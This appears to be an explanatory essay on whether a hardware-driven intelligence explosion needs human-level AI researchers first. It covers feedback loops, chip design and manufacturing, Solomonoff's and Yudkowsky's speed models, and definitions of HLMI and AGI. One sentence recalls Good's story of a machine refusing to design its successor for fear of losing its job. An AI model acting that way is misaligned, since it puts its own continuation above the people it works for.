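# Does a Hardware-Bound Intelligence Explosion Need Human-Level AI First?

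## The hardware feedback loop and what "hardware-bound" means

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine capability driven by machines improving machines. It is hardware-bound when its pace depends on how fast computing hardware improves. Machines design better chips, which run more capable machines, which then design even better chips. The classic accounts assume that this cycle starts only when machines match human researchers.

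The modern idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People would need to invent nothing more after that, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The argument depends on this process repeating. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good takes it for granted that the second machine can design a third, the third a fourth, and so on, each better at the job than the last.

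Good's original account of the intelligence explosion already included hardware. He recalled a science-fiction story about a machine that refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and replied that the machine could still improve "by acquiring new equipment". He also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect at all, they might be able to build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He did not ask in that passage whether the partnership could start an explosion by itself.

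### Three feedback loops

"Designing better machines" covers several kinds of work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) separates software advances (better data, algorithms, code and research processes) from hardware advances, which raise the quality and quantity of computing equipment. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, splits the hardware side in two, which gives three loops.

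In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods of its successors on existing computers. Suppose a model at an AI company finds a training procedure that reaches the same result with half the computation. The company then trains a more capable model on the same chips with the same budget, and uses that model to improve the training procedure again. Parts of this loop already run with little human labour. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025.

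In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips through design and manufacturing research. For example, an AI system might rearrange a processor's circuits so that signals travel shorter distances, and the new chip does 20% more arithmetic on the same electricity. A factory makes the chip with its existing equipment, and data centres install it. The same power supply can then run more copies of the AI system or a larger successor, which start work on the next chip. Ord counts two ways of entering this loop, through better designs for the current manufacturing process and through new tools and processes for making faster chips.

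The chip production loop increases the number of chips, and it would work even if the chips never got any better. Robots build and run a factory, its chips are used to train better AI, and that AI designs robots that build the next factory faster. Forethought includes mining and transporting raw materials in this loop, so it involves far more physical labour than the other two loops.

The hardware loop consists of the chip technology loop and the chip production loop. Forethought expects the software loop to start before either of them, and all three to run at the same time if they all start.

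A feedback loop can exist without causing an explosion. If doubling research effort less than doubles the thing being researched, progress speeds up sharply when machines take over the research, then slows down. If it more than doubles it, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before.

### How an AI chip gets made

Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, do not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading chips, though Huawei relies on a separate supply chain because of American export controls, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

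Chip design begins with a specification. Architects decide how many processing cores the chip will have, how much power it may draw and how fast its clock will run, weighing what customers want against what the factory can make. They have to choose the factory early because it supplies designers with a process design kit, a package of data on what its manufacturing process allows.

Logic designers then describe the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The text resembles a computer program, but it specifies circuits and which data move between which storage cells at each clock tick. Verification engineers check the description with simulations and formal proofs, which often takes more effort than writing it, according to the introductory guide *How a chip is designed*.

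Writing a chip's logic faster does not necessarily finish the chip sooner. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) separates the time needed to construct a candidate design, to establish that it is acceptable, and to put it into physical form. If construction gets faster, the other two steps may then limit the pace. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which 14% of chip projects reported that their first manufactured version worked and 75% reported falling behind schedule. Respondents were describing their own projects and a vendor paid for the survey, so the figures are a rough guide to how hard checking is.

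Layout comes next. Software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence converts the logic into a list of gates and the connections between them. Physical design engineers then use other programs to place the gates on the silicon, distribute the clock signal and route the wires, repeating each step until the design passes its checks. This produces a file of geometric shapes, which they send to the factory after a last round of tests. Sending the file is called tape-out because it used to travel on tape. Mistakes become very expensive soon afterwards, when the factory turns the file into photomasks, the stencils it uses to print the circuit. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, citing people familiar with the process.

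A chip factory builds the circuit in layers on a silicon disc, usually 300 millimetres across. For each layer, it deposits a film of material, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. The most advanced machines for printing these patterns all come from ASML, a Dutch company. Machines already do nearly all the handling inside the factory, while engineers and technicians oversee, maintain and tune the line.

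After that, a packaging plant cuts the disc into chips, tests them and encases the good ones. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and TSMC joins it to the processor in a single package. The packages go into servers, the servers into racks, and the racks into data centres that must deliver around 1,000 watts to every chip. Epoch AI notes that output grows only as fast as the slowest part of this chain. Memory was probably the tightest constraint in late 2025.

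A "hardware researcher" may be a logic designer, a verification engineer, a layout specialist or a process engineer who works out how to etch narrower trenches. Hardware research covers both chip design, which runs from specification to a layout ready for manufacture, and process technology, the methods and machines a factory uses to make chips. The difference matters for automation because a chip designer produces only files until tape-out, when the design goes to the factory, and software can test much of that work. A process engineer has to run real wafers and measure them, so an AI system could be very good at layout and still be of no use in the factory. The two professions also depend on each other, since factories review designs and tell designers what the factory cannot make.

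### Two meanings of "hardware-bound"

Hardware can either limit an intelligence explosion or drive it. Suppose H is the computing power in service and c is the computing power one machine researcher needs, so N = H/c machine researchers can run at once. If human engineers are the ones who raise H, hardware is a limit, because N grows only as fast as people can improve and build chips, plus whatever better software adds by lowering c. If the machine researchers do the hardware research themselves, hardware drives the explosion, because the growth of H depends on N, and so on H itself.

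Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) set out the ceiling version after a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. They argued that if computing power is the scarce ingredient, the first human-level AI will need about as much of it as its builders can afford. Little will be left for extra copies, so the explosion will at first go no faster than hardware grows. If ideas are the scarce ingredient, chips will have kept improving while researchers were stuck. There will then be a hardware overhang, meaning that more computing power is already in place than the first human-level AI needs to run. Its owners could start a great many copies at once, and the explosion would be sudden.

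Recent estimates suggest that AI companies could run millions of AI workers. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that they work on for up to eight hours, so this capacity corresponds to some 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a factor of ten either way. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* made a similar calculation, limited to tasks that AI could already do, and got 7 million. *Economic impact of AI*, also from Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time. The 20 million figure assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computation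 to run as today's models, and it could be far too high if such a system has to think for much longer. Still, the 2010 picture of a first system with hardly any copies no longer looks likely. Training a large model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so a company with enough computing power to train the model can usually run many copies.

Hardware can still be a ceiling in another way, because researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

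$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, α is the weight on computing power, and ρ measures how easily labour can stand in for computing power. If today's values of K, L and Y are all 1 and ρ is negative, the term with L shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, and Y can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With α at one half and ρ at −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, software progress can reach at most about six times today's speed, however many machine researchers are added. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is about 32 times.

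Forethought thinks the true value for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and estimates from factories cover only small changes in the ratio of workers to machines. Its best argument is that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of experiments anyone could run near the scale of the largest training runs fell, because those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Chan and colleagues are less sure. The limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. Forethought itself puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective computing power within a year on existing hardware at only 10–40%.

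The ceiling matters to the hardware loop because existing chips can run only so many machine researchers to design the next ones. And if a shortage of computing power stalls the software loop, further growth has to come from more and better chips. Even with people in charge, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

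From here on, "hardware-bound intelligence explosion" means one in which machine-made progress in hardware drives the growth and sets its pace. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled such an explosion in 1985. In his model, machines take over the labour behind the steady doubling of computer speeds, and each doubling shortens the wait for the next. Ord calls the model instructive but lists several omissions, including the rising labour and capital that each doubling has required and the time a factory needs to turn out a new generation. Very rough estimates in Forethought's study of the three loops suggest that physical limits leave the hardware loop a lot of room to grow. Chip technology could improve perhaps a hundredfold within the current approach and a millionfold before it nears the energy limits of ordinary computing. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold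 on the energy available on Earth.

### Necessity, sufficiency and timing

None of this settles how capable the machines have to be. Human-level ability may not be necessary, because the hardware loop might sustain itself while machines do only part of the work and people do the rest. It may not be sufficient either, because machines could equal the best engineers at Nvidia and TSMC and still wait on factories, power and materials. Forecasts usually address only when machines will match human researchers, and that date marks the start of the explosion only if matching them is both necessary and sufficient. If partial automation is enough, the explosion could begin earlier, and if factories hold it up, it will begin later.

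## The argument that machines must match human researchers first

The usual argument that an intelligence explosion must start with human-level machines is about speed. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the outcome a "speed explosion". He traced the argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, and quoted a shorter version from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky starts from the claim that "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." A subjective year is the amount of thinking a person does in a year, so a machine that thinks twice as fast as a person does two subjective years of thinking in one calendar year.

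The argument has four premises, though its authors usually leave the last one unstated:

1. Hardware doubles in speed after a fixed amount of research, as much as human researchers do in two years.
2. Machines can do that research, at first no faster than people.
3. Machines running on hardware that is twice as fast think twice as fast.
4. Only thinking takes time. As soon as the machine researchers have designed faster hardware, they are running on it.

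If all four hold, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. Machines that have just matched human researchers need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. If D is the time human researchers need for one doubling, the waits add up to

$$T = D\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 2D$$

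If D is two years, the total approaches four years but never exceeds it, because each wait takes half the remaining time.

| Doubling | Speed compared with the start | Wait, machine researchers | Time since start, machine researchers | Time since start, human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 4 times | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3rd | 8 times | 6 months | 3.5 years | 6 years |
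| 4th | 16 times | 3 months | 3.75 years | 8 years |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 34 hours | just under 4 years | 20 years |
| 20th | about 1 million times | 2 minutes | just under 4 years | 40 years |

The bottom rows are not a forecast, because nobody could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes. Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the generation time, the time one full turn of the loop takes, to fall towards zero. Yudkowsky has since marked his essay obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends in later work.

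The last column shows what happens without the premise that machines can do the research. Faster computers finish human engineers' simulations sooner but do not make the engineers think faster, and the argument counts only thinking time. Two subjective years of human work still take two calendar years after the tenth doubling, so the wait between doublings never shrinks.

This would work even if the machines could do all the research but only at a tenth of human speed. Human engineers would still produce the first four doublings in eight years. By then the hardware would be 16 times faster, so the machines would think 1.6 times as fast as people. They could take over the research, and the remaining waits would add up to two and a half years. Ordinary hardware progress makes up for slowness, but it does not help a machine that cannot do some part of the research at all.

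### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff got a similar result from cheaper computing. As computing gets cheaper, the same budget buys more machine researchers. His model tracks the size of the computer science community, c, which counts people and machines together and equals 1 at the start, when there are only people. It also tracks x, the computing power that a dollar buys, which starts at 1 as well. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. An R of 1 would buy, in one year at the starting price, as many machine researchers as there are human ones. He wrote two equations:

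$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

The community grows by as many machines as the budget buys, and the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at about 0.173, which makes the price halve every four years while people work alone. Once machine researchers equal human ones in number, c is 2 and the price halves every two years. Together the equations give

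$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A}{2}\left(c^2 - 1\right) + R$$

Because c appears squared, the community grows faster than any exponential and becomes infinite at a definite date. In Solomonoff's main case, 10,000 machine researchers would cost $100 million and their owners would spend $10 million a year, so R is 0.1. The community then doubles after about five years, reaches ten times its original size after almost ten, and becomes infinite after about eleven. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

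Solomonoff's equations contain no human-level threshold, so machine researchers speed up progress as soon as the first one starts work. If each did only a tenth of a computer scientist's work, the effect would be the same as cutting the budget to a tenth. By his figures, this would move the date of infinity from about 11 years away to about 21, delaying the explosion but not preventing it.

This assumes that ten machines, each a tenth as productive as a computer scientist, can replace one scientist. That is plausible for running tests or trying out thousands of circuit layouts. The assumption fails if the machines cannot do part of the job at all, because a thousand of them could not do it either. Solomonoff avoided the problem by starting his calculation at the point where machines have come close to human ability in their own fields.

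### Would matching human researchers be enough?

Jeff Hawkins founded Palm Computing and later Numenta, a company that models its software on the human neocortex. In *The Singularity*, a 2008 special report in IEEE Spectrum, he agreed that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly quickly, but he ruled out runaway growth. He argued that computers can only get so big and fast, so a computer that designs faster computers would end up in the same place as human engineers, only a bit sooner. Exponential growth also uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, and Hawkins saw no reason why intelligent machines should be exempt.

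How much this matters depends on how much faster hardware can get. If the limit is a hundred times faster, human engineers working at two years per doubling would reach it in about 13 years, and the machines in the argument would take just under four. If the limit is a million times faster, the engineers would take about 40 years and the machines about four. These limits are close to Forethought's near and far limits of chip technology, although only part of that improvement would go into faster thinking. Hawkins may be right that hardware would reach the same limit either way, but "a bit sooner" could mean decades.

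Defenders of the intelligence explosion need not assume unlimited growth. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) focus mainly on machines 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as people, and are willing to call even a century-long climb to that level an explosion of sorts. Ord points out that a mathematical model that predicts infinity can still fit a short period very well, and that capabilities may grow enormously in that time.

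The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a good reason for caution. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model published in 1960 predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion. Growth that accelerates for a while is therefore weak evidence that it will keep accelerating. Ord's defence still works when the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, which may be true of chips but was not true of world population.

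Thorstad also disputes the premise that each doubling takes a fixed amount of research. He cites an economic study in which research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. That makes the premise false as stated, but the time between doublings can still shrink if the research needed for each one grows by less than the researchers' speed, which doubles each time. The research needed rose 18-fold over some 21 doublings, or about 14% per doubling.

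The AI researcher Marcus Hutter raised a different difficulty in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), his reply to Chalmers. He distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a computer ran a society of machine minds, surroundings included, a thousand times faster, its inhabitants would have the same thoughts, only sooner. They would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. Chalmers makes the same distinction and does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, put the doubt more bluntly, writing in IEEE Spectrum that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems."

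Loosemore and Goertzel reply that even a mind that was only faster than ours would transform research. At a thousand times human speed, a machine scientist could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They consider greater speed a more reliable improvement than deeper thinking, because engineers have been making hardware faster for decades, while deeper thinking may have limits that nobody understands yet.

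The reply is especially strong for hardware research. People of ordinary human intelligence produced every past doubling, so having the same ideas sooner should produce similar doublings sooner. The reply may fail if a future improvement needs an idea that no human-level mind would have at any speed. Solomonoff saw this weakness in his own model. Computing kept getting cheaper only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he admitted that believing in technologies nobody had yet discovered was a matter of faith.

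Two other doubts concern experience and physical dexterity, which thinking cannot replace. Hawkins argued that intelligence comes largely from training and experience, so a bigger or faster brain is not automatically more capable. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore thought machines might surpass people intellectually and still lack something as basic as the use of fingers. Moore's doubt matters most for the chip production loop and much less for chip design.

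### Where different authors set the threshold

Good set the highest requirement, a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that was better than every engineer at design but wrote poorly would be enough for his argument.

Chalmers's argument needs only a machine slightly more intelligent than its designers. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The explosion starts with the first AI+, which he calls AI₁. If AI₁ is more intelligent than the people who built it by δ, it can design a machine that they could not. That machine, AI₂, should exceed AI₁ by at least δ, and so on up to AI++. The argument requires what Chalmers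 calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most promising place to attack the argument.

A machine that equalled its designers would not start Chalmers's explosion, since it might not build anything better than itself. It would start Yudkowsky's speed explosion, because faster chips would speed up its work. Chalmers's threshold is therefore slightly above the level of human researchers, and Yudkowsky's is exactly at that level.

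Solomonoff thought machines would have to match the whole computer science community. He expected a machine with close to human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for, such as mathematics and computer science, and then about ten years of copying until 10,000 of these machines equalled that community. In an afterthought to the paper, he suspected that far fewer would be enough, because scientists have to explain their ideas to each other in words, while the parts of one large machine can share everything directly.

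Loosemore and Goertzel's threshold is a machine "smart enough to understand its own design" and able to improve it. A machine with enough general intelligence to run a household would not qualify, just as most people could not do research in an AI laboratory. Loosemore and Goertzel date the explosion from when a qualified machine starts work at such a laboratory.

Loosemore and Goertzel's requirement that a machine understand itself fits the software loop much better than the hardware loop. A machine does not need to understand how its own mind works to design the chip it runs on, just as an Nvidia engineer does not need to understand neurons. Yet they expect that moving to faster hardware would probably be the quickest way for a machine to become more intelligent, so their requirement is stricter than that route needs.

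### Is the threshold necessary?

Good claimed that an ultraintelligent machine would be enough to set off an explosion, which leaves open whether a less capable machine could too. The speed explosion argument likewise describes what happens once machines can do the research, and does not show that an explosion couldn't start earlier. Anyone who argues that human-level ability is required has to explain why weaker machines would fail to start one.

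Chalmers wrote that an intelligence explosion "need not start at the human level". A system far less intelligent than a person could start one if it could produce a more intelligent successor, which could do the same in turn. He doubted that such systems would exist, because humans are the clearest known case of designers able to create something more intelligent than themselves. His best theoretical example was the Gödel machine, a proposed program that nobody had built, which would rewrite its own code when it could prove that the change was an improvement.

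Chalmers also considers people who extend their own abilities with technology, and he counts a person with brain implants or sufficiently powerful external tools as an artificial system. If such a person were more intelligent than any unaided human, they would qualify as AI+ and could start an explosion. By that definition, a team of chip engineers with very good AI tools could cross the threshold before any machine matched an engineer on its own. He expected this kind of enhancement to be at most a first stage, because the speed of a biological brain is limited.

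Loosemore and Goertzel call their threshold an "absolute prerequisite". This is partly a matter of definition, because they exclude the build-up to the first qualified machine from the explosion so that their question stays separate from the debate over whether anyone could build such a machine. But they also argue that without a machine researcher there would be "just growth as usual", because the pace would still depend on how deeply and quickly people can think.

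Loosemore and Goertzel are right about machines whose range of skills stays fixed, as the arithmetic of the four-year schedule shows. Suppose machines take over half of the research behind each doubling and finish it instantly. The engineers then need one year per doubling instead of two. Faster chips do not shorten that year, so every later doubling also takes a year. Hardware improves twice as fast as before, but there is no explosion. The doubling time keeps shrinking only if machines go on taking over more of the engineers' half. Loosemore and Goertzel's argument does not cover machines that learn to do more of the job each time the hardware improves.

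## What matching human researchers could mean

The classic authors put the start of the explosion somewhere near human ability. That could mean the ability of an average adult or of everyone at Nvidia and TSMC combined, and the choice can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to beat people at every task, and others when machines would be able to beat people in every occupation. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers were about 70 years apart.

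### Every task and every job

The question about tasks concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and several co-authors have used this wording since their first survey in 2016. They included cost because, as they wrote in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), machines that did every task more cost-effectively would have profound social consequences. Respondents have to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and judge what machines could do, whether or not anyone would adopt them.

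This is a demanding standard for a theory about chips. The survey's task list included installing the electrical wiring in a new house, so a machine that outperformed every engineer at Nvidia but could not do that would not qualify as HLMI.

Grace and colleagues could not explain the 70-year gap. Respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about whole occupations, or pictured employers replacing people, although the question ruled that out. When respondents named an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in the sciences (77). Engineering was not among the five most common fields. If respondents were right, machines would be able to do nearly everything else by the time they matched researchers. HLMI would then arrive at about the same time as a machine researcher, and the choice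 of definition would matter little. That order looks doubtful now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code.

HLMI has had other meanings too. A 2019 survey, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes, changed "high-level" to "human-level". An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used the abbreviation for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is much easier to achieve. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, took the standard wording to include robotics, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that what appears to be the same survey covered every *cognitive* task. The second reading leaves out most of the work of technicians who maintain a chip factory, which the first includes.

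In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in a passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted in *robo habilis*. AI programs would pass when they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. His sample list ran from computer programmer and paralegal to dishwasher and roofer's helper, so the test includes physical work. It is still a lower bar than HLMI, because machines need only do each job acceptably and Nilsson set no limit on cost. He also proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adapted the test so that machines would need only the potential to automate economically important jobs. He suggested checking for that potential with a vocational exam for each job.

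### Recent definitions of AGI

Some recent definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) measure thinking ability and others measure work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures thinking ability, and defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, memory and hearing, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability contributes a tenth of the score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. The definition deliberately leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

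Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a similar measure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They would give the same tests of ten mental faculties to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A system that scored above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They measure speed separately, partly because it depends on hardware. Faster chips would therefore leave a system's profile of abilities unchanged, even if they made it a much more productive researcher.

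Hendrycks and colleagues think that letting a model look facts up in a search engine masks its weak memory, whereas Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Testing the whole system suits chip design better, since human engineers also need software to lay out a modern processor.

A system could pass both tests and still be unable to design a chip, because most well-educated adults could not design one. It could presumably learn, as some adults do, and a fast machine might learn quickly. But few people who study chip design become leading architects, so being able to learn does not guarantee that a machine would match the best engineers. A machine could also be a good engineer and fail the AGI tests. Hendrycks and colleagues give 1% of the score for rhythm and another 1% for musical judgment, and neither skill helps with placing transistors.

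Definitions based on work are more relevant to the question about chips, but they can still fail to answer it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, much as OpenAI's charter does. Hardware engineers are a tiny part of the workforce, so machines could meet this definition without being able to do any hardware engineering.

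The Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. The definition explicitly covers chip design at a high professional standard. However, it leaves out up to a tenth of those tasks in each job, which might include deciding what kind of chip to build, and it excludes the hands-on part of process research.

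### Definitions limited to research

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used "human-level AI" to mean a machine that matches people in virtually every domain. But their intelligence explosion needs only one ability. It begins once programmers build an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design", according to a passage that Magnus Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Hendrycks and colleagues use different terms for research ability and general ability. "Recursive AI" can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without people, and "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. They note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

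*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful definition for hardware. It uses "R&D automatability" for the point at which AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at an equal cost. Only the results matter, so a better circuit that a machine finds by trying a billion layouts counts as much as one that an engineer finds by reasoning. R&D may be automatable long before it is automated, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in these jobs.

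Cunningham and colleagues distinguish R&D automatability from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour. Machines could do all the research and still not speed it up for long if each improvement were harder to find than the last or some other input ran short.

Researcher parity is R&D automatability applied to hardware. It means that machines can do all the work of human hardware researchers equally well and at no greater cost. The table compares the main definitions.

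| Definition | Work covered | Human standard | Number of machines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, standard wording | Every task | Better than human workers | Any | Lower than human workers |
| HLMI, older wording | Most professions | Typical human | One | No limit |
| Employment test | Ordinary jobs, including physical ones | Acceptable work | Any | No limit |
| AGI as thinking ability | Thinking only | Well-educated adult | One system | No limit |
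| AGI as professional work | Non-physical occupations | 90th-percentile professional | One system | Up to five times human labour |
| R&D automatability | Research | Human researchers' improvements | Any | Equal to human researchers |
| Researcher parity | Hardware research | Human hardware researchers | Any | No greater than human researchers |

The choice of human standard matters because people differ so much in skill, as Loosemore and Goertzel pointed out about AI design. "Average" has to mean the average hardware researcher, and even that may be too low. If most of the important ideas come from one engineer in a hundred, progress would still depend on a few people after machines matched the other 99.

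The number of machines also matters. One machine as good as one engineer would change little at a company with thousands of engineers. But software is easy to copy, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading AI company could already run millions of machine researchers at once if each needed about as much computation as today's models. With that many copies, AI could soon go from matching one engineer to matching the whole industry, but this could take many years if each copy needs an enormous amount of computing power.

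### A brilliant machine that costs too much

Suppose a machine is as good as the best chip engineer but costs 100 times as much as people doing the same work. It could do the engineer's job in Nilsson's test. If its other abilities were just as strong, it would also be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. But it would not meet the standard definition of HLMI or the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows at most five times the cost of human labour. It also would not meet the definitions of R&D automatability or researcher parity.

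An example with made-up numbers shows why the cost matters. A chip company pays 250 engineers $400,000 each, or $100 million a year. A machine that does the work of one engineer costs $40 million a year, all of it for computing. Every two years, the human engineers double the computing power that a dollar buys, which halves the machine's cost.

| Years from start | Yearly cost of one machine engineer | Machine engineers that $100 million buys |
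|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 million | 2.5 |
| 4 | $10 million | 10 |
| 8 | $2.5 million | 40 |
| 12 | $625,000 | 160 |
| 14 | $312,500 | 320 |

The machines are brilliant from the start, but people are cheaper for about 13 years. After 14 years, the company can afford more machine engineers than human ones. If the company switches to machines then, and research output is proportional to the number of engineers, the next doubling takes about a year and a half instead of two years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doublings after the switch take about three years in total, as in the speed argument.

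If new algorithms also halved each machine's computing needs every year, machines would become cheaper than people sooner, after about four and a half years. A company might buy a few much earlier, because getting a chip to market a month sooner can be worth far more than a few salaries. Those machines would help one project as two or three excellent engineers would, but they could not replace 250 people.

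A machine that is good enough but too expensive can start the loop once human engineers or better algorithms have made it cheap enough, but until then the loop depends on people.

### A million weak agents

Suppose that a million cheap agents, each worse than an average engineer, together produce more than a human design team. The standard definition of HLMI refers to "machines" in the plural, so the agents could count together for chip design, but whether they meet the definition also depends on the other tasks in the economy. No single agent could hold an engineer's job, and the AGI tests would give a similar answer if someone tested one agent. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, and the result might be quite different. R&D automatability is the easiest to judge because it depends only on the improvements and their cost. If the agents produce equal improvements for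 the same money, chip design is automatable.

Ord describes a "stepping-on-toes effect", in which twice as many researchers working at the same time get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. In the standard formula, research output grows as L^λ, where L is the amount of research labour and λ is at most 1. If each agent does a tenth of an engineer's work, a million agents supply as much labour as 100,000 engineers, or 400 times the 250 in the example. If λ is 1, they produce 400 times as much research. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 20 times as much, which is still a large gain. In the example, an agent that does a tenth of an engineer's work is better value than an engineer if it costs less than $40,000 a year.

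Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to weigh numbers against ability. They model the effective number of AI researchers as

$$N = K\,C^{\gamma}$$

K is the amount of computing power that runs the machine researchers, and C is their capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure C as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Existing estimates put γ, which sets how much capability counts relative to computing power, between about 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra point on the index is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Claude Opus 4.7. A model ten points behind another would need roughly 4.5 to 20 times as many copies to do as much research. Cunningham and colleagues consider these estimates out of date, and γ could be higher for research than for the tasks in the older studies.

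The formula also assumes that more agents can make up for less ability at any level, and it is most likely to fail there. As with Solomonoff's machines, a thousand agents that each cannot do some step of the work may not be able to do it together either, though groups sometimes can do what no member can. An agent that proposes a flawed design may still be useful if other agents reliably catch the flaw. A group of weak agents could start the loop if, between them, they can do every part of the job at a competitive cost.

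### Machines with a missing skill

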